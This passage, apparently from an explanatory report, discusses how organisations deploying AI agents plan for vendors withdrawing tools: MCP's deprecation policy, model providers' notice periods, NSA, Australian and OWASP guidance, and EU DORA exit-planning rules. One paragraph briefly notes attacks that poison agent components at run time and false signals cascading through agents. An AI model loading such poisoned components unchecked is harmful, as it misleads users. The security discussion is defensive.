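A second vendor also lets the agent cross-check lookups. If two sources give different train times, the agent can report the conflict before it books. But the company has to review and keep an account with another vendor, which will see its travel plans.

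### How much notice do vendors promise?

Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, which came with MCP's July 2026 revision, sets out how the project retires parts of the protocol. A feature is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature stays in the specification, but new software shouldn't adopt it. It must stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it, and the project can then remove it only in a new revision. If the project deprecated a feature in a revision released on 28 July 2026 and published further revisions in March and November 2027, it could remove the feature in November at the earliest.

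Each proposal to deprecate a feature must explain how to move off it, or state that nobody needs to. The most fully supported development kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their code and should issue a warning when a program uses it. Such a warning can reach people who never see an announcement.

The project can shorten the twelve months to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. HTTP+SSE, an older way of carrying messages, also gets less time. The project had described it as deprecated since March 2025, and under the list of deprecated features by Model Context Protocol (2026), it becomes eligible for removal three months after the policy became final. An inventory should therefore record how each server carries its messages. According to the software company Zuplo, no feature has yet gone through the whole process.

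The policy covers only the protocol, so the railway could follow it and still close its ticket server tomorrow. Nwodo argues that tool owners should copy the policy by giving each tool a version, a named owner and a published end date, and by telling users what will replace it. Nwodo draws on experience with companies that launch a new version and leave the old one running. An agent may keep calling the old version and getting slightly wrong answers, though Nwodo gives no figures for how often this happens. According to the MCP PHP SDK's *Deprecation policy*, the maintainers of MCP's PHP library already apply the twelve months to their own code.

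Model providers promise less notice. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days. A company can compare the promised period with how long its rehearsal took. If changing and testing a model takes 90 days, 60 days' notice is too short, and the company needs a tested alternative before the notice arrives.

An operator can lose a vendor's service without useful notice. In TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, Ben Lipczynski of the company Origina writes that many organisations lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models seemingly overnight because of an outside decision, and that Anthropic later restored it. He concludes that a contract alone can't guarantee access, and that companies should plan how they would operate if their access changed overnight.

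### What do official guidance and law require?

Two other texts matter besides the government guidance. One is the list of ten risks for AI agents by OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security advice. The other, and the only binding one, is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Tools chosen at run time |
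|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on MCP | US national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors | Urges caution unless something checks a tool's origin or authorises its use |
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Warns about untrusted code and recommends an approved list |
| OWASP list | Developers, security teams and managers | Includes attacks on components that agents load as they run |
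| DORA | EU financial firms, and technology suppliers that regulators designate as critical | Has no specific rule |

The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without being approved again. It prefers maintained servers, run locally where possible, and notes that many popular ones no longer have active maintainers. Its nine recommendations are about security, and none covers planning for a vendor's withdrawal. The Australian Signals Directorate covers failure better but is stricter about use, advising organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This might exclude an agent that spends the company's money.

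OWASP's list is useful mainly for deciding what to rehearse. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link its supply chain entry to MCP and A2A components that attackers poisoned at run time. Another entry covers cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems and grows more harmful. A rehearsal could check whether a wrong train time also reaches the calendar and the expense claim.

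DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* summarises. Its articles on outside suppliers follow much the same steps as the travel agent's plan. A firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace or is closely connected to another supplier the firm uses. For those functions, it must also identify alternatives and document, test and review its exit plans.

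The contract for a critical function must include notice periods and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A right to cancel alone doesn't satisfy the law. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports the company Copla's argument that a firm can have a contractual right to leave a supplier and still be unable to do so in practice.

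DORA applies less clearly to tools that an agent finds for itself. The law defines technology services as ones that a supplier provides "on an ongoing basis", according to Springlex's *Article 28 General principles*. A server that an agent uses every day probably meets this definition, but one it calls once might not. Firms must also investigate a supplier before they sign a contract, and an agent that adds a server mid-task leaves no time for that. A volunteer who runs a server is also unlikely to agree to a transition period. The law never mentions agents, but on a plain reading, a bank shouldn't let one add unknown suppliers to a critical function.

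### Who should be responsible?

MCP's maintainers place most of the responsibility on the people who build with it. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, MCP's specification states that the protocol can't enforce consent or tool safety, and leaves both to hosts, clients and servers. The limit is partly technical, because a message format can't detect whether a host showed the user a request. But the NSA considers MCP's design "underspecified", and Maloyan and Namiot argued that a protocol shouldn't leave such choices to each host. Without enforcing anything, the maintainers could do more to prepare users for tool withdrawals, for example by adding a standard shutdown date field to tool definitions so that clients could warn users in advance.

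OX Security proposed that marketplaces verify developers, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign control of harmful updates to the registry first. The people who run registries can argue that they hold only pointers to other people's software, but a registry can remove a bad entry for everyone who uses it, which no single agent operator can do. A registry could also test whether listed servers still respond and mark those that don't, though it can't keep a volunteer's server running.

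Nwodo argues that server authors expect fair notice of protocol changes, so they owe the same notice to the people whose agents use their tools. This argument is persuasive for a company that charges for its tool, and for the internal tools Nwodo mostly has in mind, where the owner and the users have the same employer. Notice is harder to demand from a volunteer who gave the code away, normally under a licence that disclaims any warranty.

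Under EU law, a financial firm that uses an outside supplier remains "fully responsible" for meeting its own legal obligations, according to the text on EUR-Lex. This makes the firm answerable to its regulator, but doesn't determine whether it can recover its losses from the supplier.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, also favours control by the organisation that deploys the agent. With more than a handful of servers, a central gateway can apply the same rules to all of them. Without one, security depends on each server's developer. Dhamsania says Microsoft and the NSA reached this conclusion independently, but that overstates the NSA's position. The NSA suggests ordinary proxies and firewalls, but it describes proxies designed for MCP as immature and advises caution in using them. A gateway also adds a shared point of failure, because all five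 of the travel agent's tools would stop if it went down.

Deploying organisations have to plan for losing a tool, because suppliers don't know what each customer uses their tools for. The railway can announce that its server will close on 1 June, but only the travel company knows that an employee has to be in Leeds on 2 June. Organisations can reply that they have no way to inspect a remote server, and that a small company can't negotiate terms with a large vendor. These limits are a good reason to expect notice and honest records from suppliers, in addition to the organisation's own planning.
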